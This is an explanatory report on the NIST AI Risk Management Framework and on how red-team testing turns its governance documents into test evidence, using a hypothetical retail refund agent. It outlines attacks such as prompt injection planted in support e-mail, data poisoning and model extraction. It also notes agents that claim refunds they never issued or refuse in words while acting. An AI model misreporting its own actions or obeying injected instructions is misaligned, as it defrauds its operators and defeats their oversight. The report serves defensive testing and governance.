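# The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and Red-Team Testing: From Governance Documents to Test Evidence

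## The framework, its four functions, and red teaming

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide to managing the risks of artificial intelligence systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, released version 1.0 on January 26, 2023. Organizations use the framework to decide which policies, roles, records and checks they need before and after they deploy an AI system.

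Red teaming, one of those checks, is structured testing in which people or programs act as adversaries and try to make a system fail, so that its owner learns of a flaw before a real attacker finds it. The framework grew out of organizational risk management, while red teaming came from military planning and computer security. The two are connected because an organization that has written down how it will control the risks of an AI system needs some way to find out whether the controls work.

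### How the framework came about

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to produce a resource for organizations that design, develop, deploy or use AI, according to the framework's *Executive Summary* (2023). NIST then spent 18 months developing the text with more than 240 organizations from industry, universities, civil society and government, by its own count in the *AI Risk Management Framework*. It held three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts.

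NIST defined an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for given objectives. This definition covers both credit-scoring models and chatbots. Version 1.0 came out only about two months after ChatGPT's public release and contains little that is specific to systems that generate language or images.

The first part of the framework discusses how to think about risk and lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A trustworthy system is valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair, with harmful bias managed. Red teaming most obviously tests security and resilience, but an attack can also expose failures of safety, privacy or fairness. NIST also says that AI risks are harder to manage than those of ordinary software, because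 the data behind a system can change over time, sometimes unexpectedly, and because the complexity of systems and their surroundings makes failures hard to detect. Both are reasons to doubt that one round of testing before launch is enough.

### Functions, categories and subcategories

The second part, the Core, has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

Under Govern, an organization sets its policies on AI risk, assigns responsibility for them and builds the habits that make people follow them. Under Map, it establishes a particular system's context, including its purpose, its users, the people it could harm and the ways it could fail. Under Measure, it tests for those risks, analyzes them and tracks them, with numbers where possible and judgment where not. Under Manage, it ranks the risks, decides which to reduce and which to accept, decides whether to proceed with the system,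 and prepares for incidents. Govern applies at every stage, while an organization can apply the other three to one system at one stage of its life.

The framework divides its four functions into 19 categories and those categories into 72 subcategories. Each subcategory is a numbered outcome, a short description of something that should be true of the organization or its system. For example, MEASURE 2.7 is the seventh outcome in the second category of the Measure function and concerns security and resilience.

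The framework's use of outcomes instead of instructions matters a good deal for testing. An outcome is something like "the organization has evaluated the system's security," which leaves open the method, depth and frequency of the evaluation, whereas a checklist item might read "run a penetration test every year." NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) states that the actions in the Core "do not constitute a checklist" and need not follow a set order. This flexibility lets a hospital and a software startup use the same framework. But because version 1.0 has no pass mark, two companies can both truthfully say they follow the AI RMF when one has spent an afternoon typing hostile questions into its chatbot and the other has paid a specialist team to attack its system for two months.

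Two companion documents add detail. The online Playbook lists suggested actions for every subcategory. These are also voluntary, and NIST says organizations may use as many or as few as suit them. The Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), released on July 26, 2024, fills the gap left by the timing of version 1.0. A profile adapts the framework to a particular technology or setting. This one covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including information security weaknesses and confidently stated falsehoods, and pairs them with roughly 200 suggested actions. Each action has a code that ties it to the Core. For example, MS-2.7-007, the seventh action under MEASURE 2.7, suggests red teaming. The profile is therefore much more specific than the Core about what to do, but an organization can adopt it and still skip any action in it.

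### The framework in December 2026

Version 1.0 is still the current edition, but NIST is revising it. The White House AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion; and climate change. NIST's web pages still carried notices of a revision in progress in mid-2026, and no new draft appears to have come out by early December. Meanwhile, NIST has kept building on the existing text, releasing a concept note in April 2026 for a further profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

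How much the framework will change is uncertain. In February 2026 the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations wrote to the Commerce Department, which they expected to make "targeted modifications," and asked it to keep the core structure and functions. They praised the framework for giving all parties a "common language," according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026). The associations had a stake in the outcome because they spoke for companies that had "invested heavily" in using version 1.0. Still, the three subjects marked for removal affect the parts of the framework about bias, environmental effects and the spread of false information, which are not closely related to security testing. The outcomes most relevant to red teaming therefore have a fair chance of surviving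 the revision.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which requires executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their communications, reports and other non-statutory documents. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the new term covers the same technologies for now, and that the order changes no statute and does not require agencies to alter historical documents.

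NIST's center for testing advanced AI has had three names in three years. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, dropping "safety" from the title. By late October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The framework has kept its name, and NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) page, retitled in September 2026, still lists an "AI Risk Management Framework."

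### What red teaming is

The term "red team" comes from Cold War war games, in which American planners marked their own side blue and the Soviet side red. The red team played the enemy to find what the blue side's plan had overlooked. It could do that only if it was free to act as a real opponent would, even in ways the planners found inconvenient or unlikely.

The same idea spread to computer security. In the early 1970s, US Air Force testers broke into Multics, an operating system designed with security as one of its aims. Organizations later hired red teams to imitate particular attackers and target a whole enterprise, including its staff and buildings. These exercises also test whether defenders notice an intrusion and how they respond.

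In October 2023, President Biden brought the term into federal AI policy with Executive Order 14110. The order defined AI red teaming as organized testing that looks for flaws in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. The flaws it listed included harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behavior and the potential for misuse. This was much broader than the older meaning from security, where a red team succeeds by gaining unauthorized access, because a tester who gets a discriminatory answer to an ordinary question has also found a flaw. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then the definition had spread, and NIST had described the practice in similar terms in the Generative AI Profile.

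Two officials at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps protect critical infrastructure, offer a narrower definition. In *AI Red Teaming*, Spring and Bawa define red teaming as the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems. Read strictly, this would exclude a developer's own red team, which the 2023 order allowed for. Their main point is that red teaming belongs within test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the set of checks that engineers have used on software for more than four decades.

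In ordinary engineering usage, verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it serves its purpose in actual use. Suppose a chatbot's designers list forbidden phrases and build a filter that blocks every one. The filter passes verification, but if a user then gets the forbidden answer by asking in another language, the chatbot has failed validation. Red teamers tend to find failures of this kind because they start from what an attacker wants rather than from the designers' list.

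Spring and Bawa argue that people who evaluate AI should build on software TEVV rather than invent a parallel discipline. They point out that software caused deaths long before modern AI, as in 1986, when flaws in the program of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine killed several people. Engineers also have long experience in testing whether software copes with unfamiliar conditions, as in automatic braking for cars. Both points are sound, but their claim that all software is "fundamentally probabilistic" is less convincing. They cite Rice's theorem, which concerns what can be proved about programs in general. But a program can be impossible to analyze fully in advance and still do the same thing every time it runs. They give a better example in the race condition, the type of error behind the Therac-25 deaths, where the outcome depends on the order in which operations happen to finish.

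Developers usually set language models to choose among likely words partly at random, so the same message can draw a refusal on one attempt and a forbidden answer on the next. A single failed attack is therefore very weak evidence that the next one will fail. Spring and Bawa accept that AI calls for some adaptation of the older methods, and this variation probably calls for the most.

### Benchmarks and penetration tests

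Two other kinds of test are often called red teaming. One is the benchmark, which gives every model the same questions and scores the answers the same way. A recent example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful ends. The testing company Scale AI released it in October 2026 under a partnership with CAISSI. Scale ran about 30 leading models on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The best answered roughly 67% of the dual-use questions accurately, and models that identified a question as potentially dangerous still usually answered it.

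Such a result lets readers compare models, because all thirty faced the same questions. But models can learn a fixed test that is widely distributed, which is why Scale kept its data private. A more basic limitation, which privacy doesn't fix, is that the test doesn't change in response to a model's answers. When a model refuses a question, the tester records the refusal and moves on to the next one. A red teamer instead rewords the request, splits it into innocent-looking parts or invents a pretext, and keeps going until something works or time runs out. Security researchers call this an adaptive attack, meaning one that the attacker revises in response to the defense. Real attackers work this way, so a model can score well on a fixed list of questions and still have poor resistance to a patient person. Red teams often save the attacks that worked and run them again on later versions of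 the system, which turns those attacks into a benchmark with the same limits.

An ordinary penetration test is closer to red teaming. Authorized testers look for exploitable weaknesses in a network or application, within an agreed scope and period, and report what they got into. AI systems need this too, since a chatbot runs on servers that someone can break into, and CISA has begun to receive requests for penetration tests of large language models. But a penetration tester usually looks for defects in code or configuration, while an AI red team also attacks the model's behavior, which can go wrong even when the code works as intended.

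Red teaming a model also produces different evidence from a penetration test. A penetration tester who gets in once has proved that a vulnerability exists, and engineers can often patch it. An attack on a model may work one time in fifty, and further training may lower that rate without bringing it to zero. The owner then has to decide whether the remaining rate is tolerable. Under the framework's Govern and Map functions, the organization should already have settled how much risk it is willing to bear and who may accept it.

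An organization can do all of that paperwork well and still not know how its system behaves under attack. For example, a policy may state that a customer-facing assistant must never reveal one customer's records to another, and name a manager responsible for it. The policy is good evidence of what the organization intends, and naming the manager is evidence that someone will have to answer for a failure, but neither shows whether the assistant will keep the records private. The organization needs other evidence to show that its safety and security program does what the documents say it should.

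## What the governance documents commit an organization to

An organization mostly writes promises, descriptions and decisions under Govern and Map, and an attack can test only some of them. For example, a red team can show that a promise about customer privacy is false, but it can't disprove a chart of job titles. Before planning a test, someone has to find the statements in the documents that an attack could disprove.

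In a hypothetical example, an online retailer runs a customer-service agent, a language model connected to tools that let it act as well as write. The agent reads e-mail sent to the support address, looks up orders in the retailer's database, answers customers and can send refunds to their payment cards. The retailer licenses the model from an outside developer. Under the retailer's policy, the agent may issue a refund only for a verified order, meaning a paid order that belongs to the person asking and that the retailer has not already refunded.

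### Policies, context and impacts

Under GOVERN 1.2 in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), an organization builds the characteristics of trustworthy AI into its policies and practices. Under GOVERN 1.4, it sets up its risk management through transparent policies, procedures and other controls. An auditor can confirm both outcomes by reading files and interviewing staff, so the retailer can largely meet them just by adopting its refund rule and explaining it to the people who run the agent.

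An attack that gets the agent to issue even one refund without a verified order shows that the agent can break the rule. The Generative AI Profile, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), helps an organization find out whether its rules work. One of its suggested actions, GV-1.2-002, is a policy of evaluating how robust the safety measures are, before deployment and regularly afterward, with both internal and external evaluators.

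Under MAP 1.1, the organization records a system's purpose, users and setting, and its assumptions about them. Red teamers should probably read the assumptions first. The retailer might have assumed that only customers with a problem write to its support address, when in fact anyone can, and the agent reads whatever arrives. This exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which an attacker supplies text that makes a model follow the attacker's instructions. NIST calls the attack direct when the attacker enters the text into the system, and indirect when the attacker plants it in material that the system is likely to retrieve. A tester who gets a refund by either route has broken the policy and shown that the retailer described the agent's setting incorrectly.

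The two outcomes under MAP 4 concern a system's components, including any from other companies. Under MAP 4.1 the organization maps the components' technical and legal risks, and under MAP 4.2 it identifies and documents the internal controls on those risks. Entries under MAP 4.2 are often the easiest for a red team to test because they describe a particular safeguard. If the retailer has recorded that a filter removes planted instructions from incoming e-mail, a tester can send such instructions and see whether they reach the model. Legal risks, such as a supplier's copyright infringement, are mostly a matter for lawyers.

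MAP 5.1 calls for an estimate of how likely each impact is and how large it would be, drawing on sources such as past uses of similar systems and public incident reports. If the retailer expects an improper refund to cost it about $50 and a tester obtains one for $4,000, the test shows that the estimate of size was wrong. The likelihood is harder to correct because it depends on both how often people try and how often they succeed. Red teaming provides evidence about the success rate but very little about how many people will attempt fraud.

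Red teaming also helps an organization write this record. Under MP-5.1-005, NIST suggests using it to find unforeseen failure modes. An organization that tests only the impacts already on its list will miss others, so testers should spend some of their time on open-ended exploration.

### Inventories, suppliers and staff

Under GOVERN 1.6, an organization keeps an inventory of its AI systems, which it claims is complete and correct. An ordinary audit is usually a cheaper way to check this than an attack, but attackers sometimes find what the auditors missed, such as a discount tool that an engineer connected during a trial and never removed.

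The inventory matters to red teamers mainly because it identifies what they are testing. In GV-1.6-003, NIST suggests that each entry for a generative system include the underlying model and its version, the means of access, known issues, and who oversees the system. Without the version number, the retailer can't tell whether last spring's test result applies to the agent it is running today.

Relying on an outside developer is a bigger problem for the retailer, which may know little about how that developer tested the model. NIST warns that a developer may not be open about its risk measurements, and that its methods may not match those of the company deploying the system. The two may also tolerate different levels of risk. A developer might see good progress in a 5% attack success rate that a company whose agent can spend money might consider far too high.

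GOVERN 6.1 therefore calls for policies on third-party risk, and GOVERN 6.2 for contingency plans in case a high-risk outside system fails. The contract terms in the Generative AI Profile include security requirements (GV-6.1-004), a right to evaluate the supplier's processes and standards (GV-6.1-006), and a clear assignment of liability for incidents and for changes to the system over time (GV-6.2-007). An attack can show that a supplier has missed a security requirement if the contract defines the requirement specifically enough, but liability for the damage depends on what the parties signed. A right to evaluate a supplier's processes may not include permission to attack its model, so it would be safer for the retailer to get that permission in writing.

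Under GOVERN 2.1, an organization also documents who is responsible for what in managing AI risk and makes sure those people know their roles. Under GOVERN 2.3, its executives take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. Tricking the agent into a refund doesn't show that the retailer failed to do either. The test is more informative if the retailer doesn't tell the staff on duty about it. The testers obtain the refund, then wait to see whether anyone notices, whether that person knows whom to call, and whether the person called has the authority to switch the agent off.

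The same exercise tests GOVERN 4.3, which calls for practices for testing, identifying incidents and sharing information. In GV-4.3-002, NIST lists the minimum that an incident report might contain, including the system, the reporter, the date, a description and the people affected. If the testers obtain twenty refunds and no report appears, the retailer has documented an incident practice but isn't following it. The Profile also suggests planning how to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk (GV-1.3-007) and regularly rehearsing the response to incidents in third-party systems (GV-6.2-003). An organization can't learn much from its documents alone about whether it could carry out either response.

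Executive responsibility is the hardest of these claims to test. An exercise can reveal that a vice president did not answer the phone, but the organization will only learn whether that vice president accepts the blame for a real loss after one has occurred.

### Risk tolerance

NIST defines risk tolerance as an organization's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. Under MAP 1.5 the organization determines its tolerances and writes them down, and under GOVERN 1.3 it uses them to decide how much risk management a system needs. An attack can show that a system carries more risk than the organization decided to bear, but it can't show the tolerance itself to be false, because a tolerance is a decision. The tolerance must also be specific enough for a test to show that the system exceeds it. Many companies write that they have "a low appetite for AI-related fraud," which hardly any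 test result would contradict.

Two suggested actions in the Generative AI Profile help make a risk tolerance definite. In GV-1.3-002, NIST suggests that organizations set minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria and review them as part of the "go/no-go" decision on deployment. In GV-4.1-002, it suggests policies for measuring risk in the context of use, with standardized protocols and exercises such as red teaming or independent external evaluation, which can produce the results to compare with those thresholds. An organization needs both actions, because people are likely to dispute results if they haven't agreed on how to measure them, and managers who haven't set a threshold can call any number acceptable once they have seen it.

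The retailer has set its threshold at an unauthorized refund in fewer than 1% of attack attempts, at 95% confidence. The 1% could come from a rough calculation. If the finance director is willing to lose $1,000 a month to fraud through the agent and the average refund is $50, the retailer can afford 20 unauthorized refunds a month, which is 1% of the roughly 2,000 attempts it expects. To reach 95% confidence, the testers must make enough attempts that a good result is unlikely to be luck.

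This calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If attackers made 20,000 attempts a month, the same budget would allow a success rate of only 0.1%. Fraudsters also repeat whatever works, so a trick that accounts for one test attempt in a hundred could account for most real attempts a week after someone posts it online. The retailer might reasonably add a second limit, such as a daily cap on the total the agent can refund, which would limit the loss even if the estimates behind the 1% were badly wrong. Still, a number with its reasoning is much better than "low appetite," because a colleague can see which assumption to challenge.

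### From a vague policy to a testable claim

Suppose the retailer's policy had originally read, "The agent will handle refunds securely and responsibly." A tester who obtained a $20 refund with a made-up story could call it a failure, and the agent's product manager could reply that generosity to customers is responsible. Nobody could settle the disagreement from the text. To make the policy testable, the retailer has to specify five things.

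| Part of the claim | For the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Anyone who can send e-mail to the support address, without a password or inside help |
| Asset | The retailer's money, which the agent can reach through its refund tool |
| Forbidden result | A refund in the payment system with no verified order behind it |
| Conditions | The agent as customers will meet it, with the same model version, instructions, tools and safeguards |
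| Threshold | An unauthorized refund in fewer than 1% of attack attempts, at 95% confidence |

Each of these choices changes what a test can find. The claim covers only outsiders, so a good result would not be evidence that the agent is safe from a dishonest employee who can edit its instructions. The retailer would need a separate claim to cover that risk.

The agent breaks this rule when it enters a forbidden refund in the payment system, regardless of what it writes. Language models sometimes report actions they have not taken, so the agent may tell a tester that a refund is on its way when no money has moved. That is a customer-service problem for the retailer, but it does not break the rule. The reverse case is worse, because an agent that refuses in writing and issues the refund anyway would pass any test that scored only its text.

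The conditions rule out the common shortcut of relying only on the developer's tests of the model. The developer did not test the model with this retailer's refund tool, order database and instructions, which an attacker would exploit. Read strictly, the conditions also mean that a test result is no longer valid once the retailer changes any of these.

The threshold has no clear meaning until the retailer defines an attempt. A tester who wins a refund with the tenth e-mail in a conversation has succeeded once in ten attempts if each e-mail counts as an attempt, but every time if the whole conversation counts as one. The retailer counts conversations because a thief cares about getting the money, not how many messages it takes.

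NIST suggests in MP-1.1-003 that organizations document plans for measuring the risks they have identified, considering past incidents, foreseeable misuse and the limits of quantitative metrics. A plan for the refund agent would start from this claim and use catalogues of known attacks to decide what the testers should try.

### Can an organization set itself an easy threshold?

The retailer chose the 1% itself. Under the framework, it could have chosen 20%, passed its own test and truthfully reported that its agent was within its risk tolerance. NIST states that the AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance," and leaves the choice of metrics and precise threshold values to human judgment.

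NIST expects organizations to follow any risk tolerance that law, regulation or their industry has already established, and to define a "reasonable" one where no guidelines exist. For a refund agent, many different tolerances could count as reasonable. NIST also says that development and deployment should stop safely where severe harms are occurring or catastrophic risks are present.

The usual reply is that people can inspect and challenge a written threshold, whereas a phrase like "securely and responsibly" gives them little to work with. An auditor who reads "20%" can ask why the retailer holds its software to a lower standard than a clerk. An insurer can raise the premium. A board member can ask who approved the figure, which the organization should be able to answer under GOVERN 2.3.

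On balance, the objection is correct that the framework can't make an organization's risk tolerance strict. Writing the tolerance down makes a lax one easier to catch, but only if someone with power over the organization, such as a regulator, a large customer or an independent board, reads it. The framework doesn't require an organization to show its thresholds to anyone outside. The date a threshold was approved matters almost as much as the figure, because a company that tests first can set the threshold just above the result, which describes how its system already performs rather than setting a standard for it.

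An organization that has no thresholds yet can plan how to reach them with two profiles that NIST describes. The Current Profile lists the risk management outcomes the organization achieves now, and the Target Profile lists the outcomes it needs. The retailer's Current Profile might show a refund policy, a named owner and no attack testing. Its Target Profile might add an approved threshold and a new test after every change of model. The retailer can turn the differences into a list of work and rank the items by risk and cost. NIST prescribes no template, and an organization can set an easy target here too.

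### What the security standards add

NIST's cybersecurity staff are working on two sets of guidance that are more specific about which safeguards an organization should be able to claim, though neither sets a tolerance.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to managing cybersecurity risk, to AI. It covers all 106 of the framework's subcategories, adding considerations for securing AI systems, using AI in defense and resisting attackers who use AI. It also proposes a priority for each subcategory under each of these three purposes, from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational). Its examples of AI in everyday business include customer service.

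Several of their considerations would make the retailer's documents more precise. They recommend including AI-specific risks in formal statements of risk tolerance and revisiting those statements often, because both threats and defenses change quickly. They would make a human responsible for an AI system's actions, which is more specific than a general description of roles. They also apply the principle of least privilege to agents, giving each one only the permissions its job requires. For the retailer, that could mean having an ordinary program, rather than the model, approve refunds after checking the order database, so an attacker who fooled the model would still have to get past that check.

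Megas and colleagues also warn that it can be impossible to predict the effect of changing a model without making the change and testing it, which is a good reason to repeat red-team tests. Yet for securing AI systems, they give learning from security tests and exercises, including AI red teaming, a priority of only 3, compared with 1 for access permissions. They caution that "foundational", their label for priority 3, does not mean unimportant, and limiting what an agent can do may well be the better first step. But an organization that followed the ranking as a schedule could put off the tests that would show whether those limits work.

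This profile is still a preliminary draft. NIST took comments on it from December 16, 2025 to January 30, 2026 and held three working sessions in April and May. NIST had planned to release a fuller version, the initial public draft, during 2026, but in mid-November the project's page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" and showed no initial public draft. The new title follows the executive order on "Super Intelligence."

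The second project starts from SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security and privacy controls. An overlay adapts controls from the catalog to a particular kind of system. NIST (2026) outlines the first AI overlay. The method is to map NIST's list of attacks on AI to controls in the catalog, identify the controls that an organization should already have, and tailor the controls to the use in question. Each entry would give the control, the stages of the system's life to which it applies, any adjustments for AI, and the relevant attack. The entry for least privilege, AC-06, would have an organization authorize only the access rights that users, services and models need. Penetration testing, CA-08, is a candidate for inclusion.

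Linking controls to attacks would be very useful to a red team, because an organization that adopted such an entry would be claiming that a particular safeguard helps against a particular attack, and testers could test that claim. But the overlays assume that the organization already has a working security program and has implemented NIST's standard set of controls for moderate-impact systems, so an organization that hasn't done this would lack the safeguards the overlays build on.

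The overlays are also behind schedule. NIST planned to issue drafts of the overview and the first overlay, on predictive AI, by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended on June 30. As of October 20, the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, listed only a concept paper from August 2025 and the January outline. The volume on agents, which would fit the retailer best, comes last in the planned order, and NIST aims to finish the series in 2027 if resources allow. In the meantime, the retailer can apply the existing least-privilege control to its refund agent, but it will have to work out the minimum permissions itself.

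## What the Measure function asks for and where red teaming fits

The retailer's refund policy now contains a claim that a test could disprove. Under the Measure function, an organization runs such tests and records the results. Measure is the largest of the framework's four functions, with 22 of the 72 subcategories. A red-team exercise can supply evidence for roughly half of those 22. Some, such as those on environmental impact and on explaining a model's output, have little to do with attackers.

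NIST says in its introduction to the Measure function that organizations should test AI systems before deployment and regularly during operation. It expects them to report results with measures of uncertainty and to develop "objective, repeatable, or scalable" testing processes. The "or" allows a process to meet only one of these criteria. Still, nobody can repeat or scale a week of improvised attacks if the tester, however talented, kept no notes, so several of the subcategories cover what the organization decides and records about the test.

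### Choosing the measurements and checking them

Under MEASURE 1.1, an organization chooses how to measure the risks it listed under Map, starting with the most significant. It also documents the risks it will not or cannot measure. Without that record, someone reading a test report with no findings can't tell whether the testers attacked the order database and failed or never tried.

NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook page for this function, suggests justifying each omission and recording the metrics that the organization considered but didn't use. The Generative AI Profile lists some likely reasons, including limited technology and resources (MS-1.1-009). A red team can contribute a list of what it left out, such as attacks in languages that none of its members speak.

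NIST also suggests working out in advance where red teaming would be most useful (MS-1.1-008), which implies that it isn't the best method for every risk. If the retailer wants to know how often its agent misreads an ordinary customer's order number, it needs a representative sample of ordinary e-mail, because testing with a collection of attacks would give the wrong rate.

MEASURE 1.2 calls for regular checks on whether the metrics are still appropriate and the existing controls effective. A red team can test a control by attacking the system with and without it. Suppose testers attack a chatbot 500 times with its input filter switched off and succeed 30 times, then make the same 500 attempts with the filter on and succeed 28 times. The filter is stopping very few of these attacks, if any, since a difference that small could easily be chance. The first run says little about the chatbot as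 its users will meet it, because they will never meet it without the filter, but it is the only way to find out what the filter contributes. (MEASURE 1.3, the other outcome in this category, brings in assessors who did not build the system.)

Under MEASURE 2.1, the organization documents its test sets, metrics and tools so that others can repeat the work. This is straightforward for a benchmark, but an adaptive attack has no fixed list of questions to document. The nearest equivalent is a full set of transcripts, with the model version, the settings and the rule for counting an attack as successful.

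The testers' instructions belong in the same file. Documenting them is NIST's suggested action MS-2.8-002, listed under transparency and accountability. The instructions matter because testers told to "get a refund any way you can" will behave differently from testers told to "try the attacks on this list," and a failure to get a refund means more in the first case.

Under MEASURE 2.13, organizations evaluate the measurements themselves. NIST warns in the AI RMF that people can oversimplify or game a metric, or come to rely on it in unexpected ways. In MS-2.13-001, it suggests showing that each metric has construct validity, meaning that it measures the concept it is meant to measure. The retailer made a decision about construct validity when it chose to count refunds in the payment system instead of reading the agent's replies. A red team can help by looking for cases where the score does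 not match the facts.

The retailer can identify failures fairly easily, because a refund either went through or didn't. Many red teams look for "harmful" or "unsafe" replies, and reasonable people disagree about which replies those are. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, describes this as a basic measurement problem and treats red teaming as an indicator of a model's potential to fail. An organization that hasn't agreed on what counts as a failure may still learn a lot from the transcripts, but a percentage calculated from them won't mean much.

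### Testing the system

Under MEASURE 2.3, an organization measures its system in conditions similar to those in which it will operate. In the Playbook, NIST suggests documenting any differences, and red-team tests almost always have some. For example, red teamers may attack a copy of the system connected to a dummy payment service that approves every request instantly, while the real service holds large refunds for review. This would make the system look weaker than it is. The system might also look stronger than it is if the test copy lacks the real system's long, messy e-mail threads.

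The Profile suggests using a purpose-built test environment, such as NIST's Dioptra platform (MS-2.3-004). It also suggests evaluating the system in real-world scenarios, which might reveal problems that a controlled test would miss (MS-4.2-002). An organization probably needs both, with the riskier attacks confined to the test environment.

MEASURE 2.6, which covers safety, is unusually demanding. The organization must demonstrate that the system is safe, that its remaining risk is within the risk tolerance, and that it can fail safely, especially when pushed beyond the limits of its knowledge. NIST suggests recreating the conditions of past incidents and near misses, and recording the range of conditions in which the system has failed safely. In MS-2.6-007, it also suggests regularly evaluating whether people can get around the safety measures.

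A red team can supply evidence on all of this, including whether the system fails safely. Testers might attack the refund agent while its order database is offline. The agent fails safely if it stops issuing refunds until the database returns, instead of accepting customers' claims without checking them.

Under MEASURE 2.7, the organization evaluates and documents the system's security and resilience. In the AI RMF, NIST describes a secure system as one whose protections preserve confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorized access and use. Resilience is the ability to return to normal after an unexpected adverse event. A successful attack can therefore show both that the protections failed and how long the organization took to recover.

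The wording of MEASURE 2.7 is much weaker than that of MEASURE 2.6. To achieve 2.6, an organization must show that its system is safe, but 2.7 sets no standard for how secure the system must be. A company could test its chatbot, carefully document that every attack succeeded, and reasonably claim to have achieved 2.7. Its managers would still have to decide under MANAGE 1.1 whether to go ahead with the chatbot, but they would have the test results to inform that decision.

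MEASURE 2.10 calls for examining privacy risk. The Playbook's suggestions are mostly about data, such as calculating how easily someone could identify individuals in a dataset. A red team can add evidence about disclosure by trying to make a system reveal one customer's address to another. It would learn almost nothing about whether the company should have collected the address, which is a question for a review of its data policies.

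### Tracking risks after launch

MEASURE 3.1 covers tracking risks over time, including unanticipated ones, and red teams can help by rerunning saved attacks on each new version of a system. MEASURE 3.2 covers risks for which no good metric exists. For these, NIST's Playbook suggests methods that include bug bounties, in which an organization pays outsiders who report flaws. A bounty works somewhat like an ongoing red-team exercise run by outsiders with skills the organization might not have thought to hire. The Playbook also cites a bounty challenge that Twitter announced in 2021 for finding bias in an algorithm.

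Neither method shows what real attackers are doing. An organization has to monitor the system in use to learn that, and NIST (2026) describes best practices and validated methods for monitoring deployed AI as still nascent. Regular red teaming partly makes up for this, but a falling success rate for last year's attacks offers little reassurance if attackers have switched to different ones.

MEASURE 4 covers feedback on whether the measurements are effective. Under 4.1 and 4.2, the organization consults people who know the setting, and under 4.3 it identifies measurable improvements or declines, partly from field data. The retailer could show the test attacks to its fraud investigators, who might point out that real thieves rarely write long, clever messages and usually send the same short one from 300 accounts. The red team provides a baseline by measuring the attacks' success rate before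 a repair, so the retailer can tell whether the repair helped.

### Where NIST names red teaming

The term "red team" does not appear anywhere in version 1.0. The closest passages are the description of security and resilience, which covers adversarial use of a model, and an appendix that lists several attacks on machine learning among the risks that earlier guidance did not fully address.

The Playbook is more direct, mentioning red teaming in four of its ten suggested actions for MEASURE 2.7. NIST suggests using red-team exercises to test a system under adversarial or stress conditions, documenting the results and the range of conditions, and looking for "mismatches between claimed and actual system performance." The last suggestion connects most closely to the governance documents because it means the red team checks claims about the system's performance.

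The remaining action concerns security tests and the metrics to track, and its examples include the rate of anomalous events, incident response times and "time-to-bypass." NIST doesn't define time-to-bypass there, but the term most naturally means how long a tester needs to get around a control. This gives more information than a record of success or failure. If testers beat a filter in 20 minutes in March and need three days to beat the improved version in June, the filter failed both times, but many attackers would give up before the third day. The comparison works only if the two groups of testers had similar skills and tools. It can also go out of date quickly, since an attacker who automates the work or copies a published method won't need three days.

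The Profile extends red teaming to generative AI. About a tenth of its suggested actions under Measure mention red teaming or the people who do it. The most important for security is MS-2.7-007, in which NIST suggests red teaming to assess resilience against the following abuses and attacks.

| Abuse or attack | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Abuse against other systems | Uses the model to help attack someone else, for example by having it write malicious code or a more convincing phishing e-mail |
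| Prompt injection | Supplies text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions |
| Adversarial examples or prompts | Crafts an input to make the model give a wrong or forbidden output |
| Data poisoning | Corrupts the data from which the model learns |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a particular record was in the training data |
| Model extraction | Reconstructs the model, or a close copy, by studying its answers |
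| Sponge examples | Sends inputs that make the model use as much time or energy as possible |

NIST presents these as examples, and testing them all equally would waste a good deal of effort. The retailer can test prompt injection, adversarial prompts and sponge examples on its own agent. It can do much less about data poisoning, because the outside developer trained the model and controls most of the data. Membership inference and model extraction mainly threaten the developer, who owns the training records and the model. For these three attacks, the retailer's best option is probably to ask what the developer tested and record the answer under MEASURE 1.1, noting that it did not measure these risks itself.

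In MS-2.10-001, NIST applies red teaming to privacy. Testers try to make a model output samples of its training data or reveal personal information, confidential information, or a user's location. MS-2.11-002 includes red teaming for bias, with counterfactual prompts that change one detail, such as a customer's apparent sex, to see whether the answer changes. In MS-4.2-001, NIST uses the broader term "adversarial testing" and suggests doing it regularly.

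### Does MEASURE 2.7 require an attack?

On a literal reading, any documented evaluation of security satisfies MEASURE 2.7. An engineer could review the system's design, scan its servers for known vulnerabilities and check its access permissions without attacking the model. This reading fits the framework, which states outcomes and leaves the method to the organization. It also fits the Profile, where several of the nine suggested actions under 2.7 involve no adversary. One is to measure the rate at which the organization carries out recommendations from security checks (MS-2.7-006).

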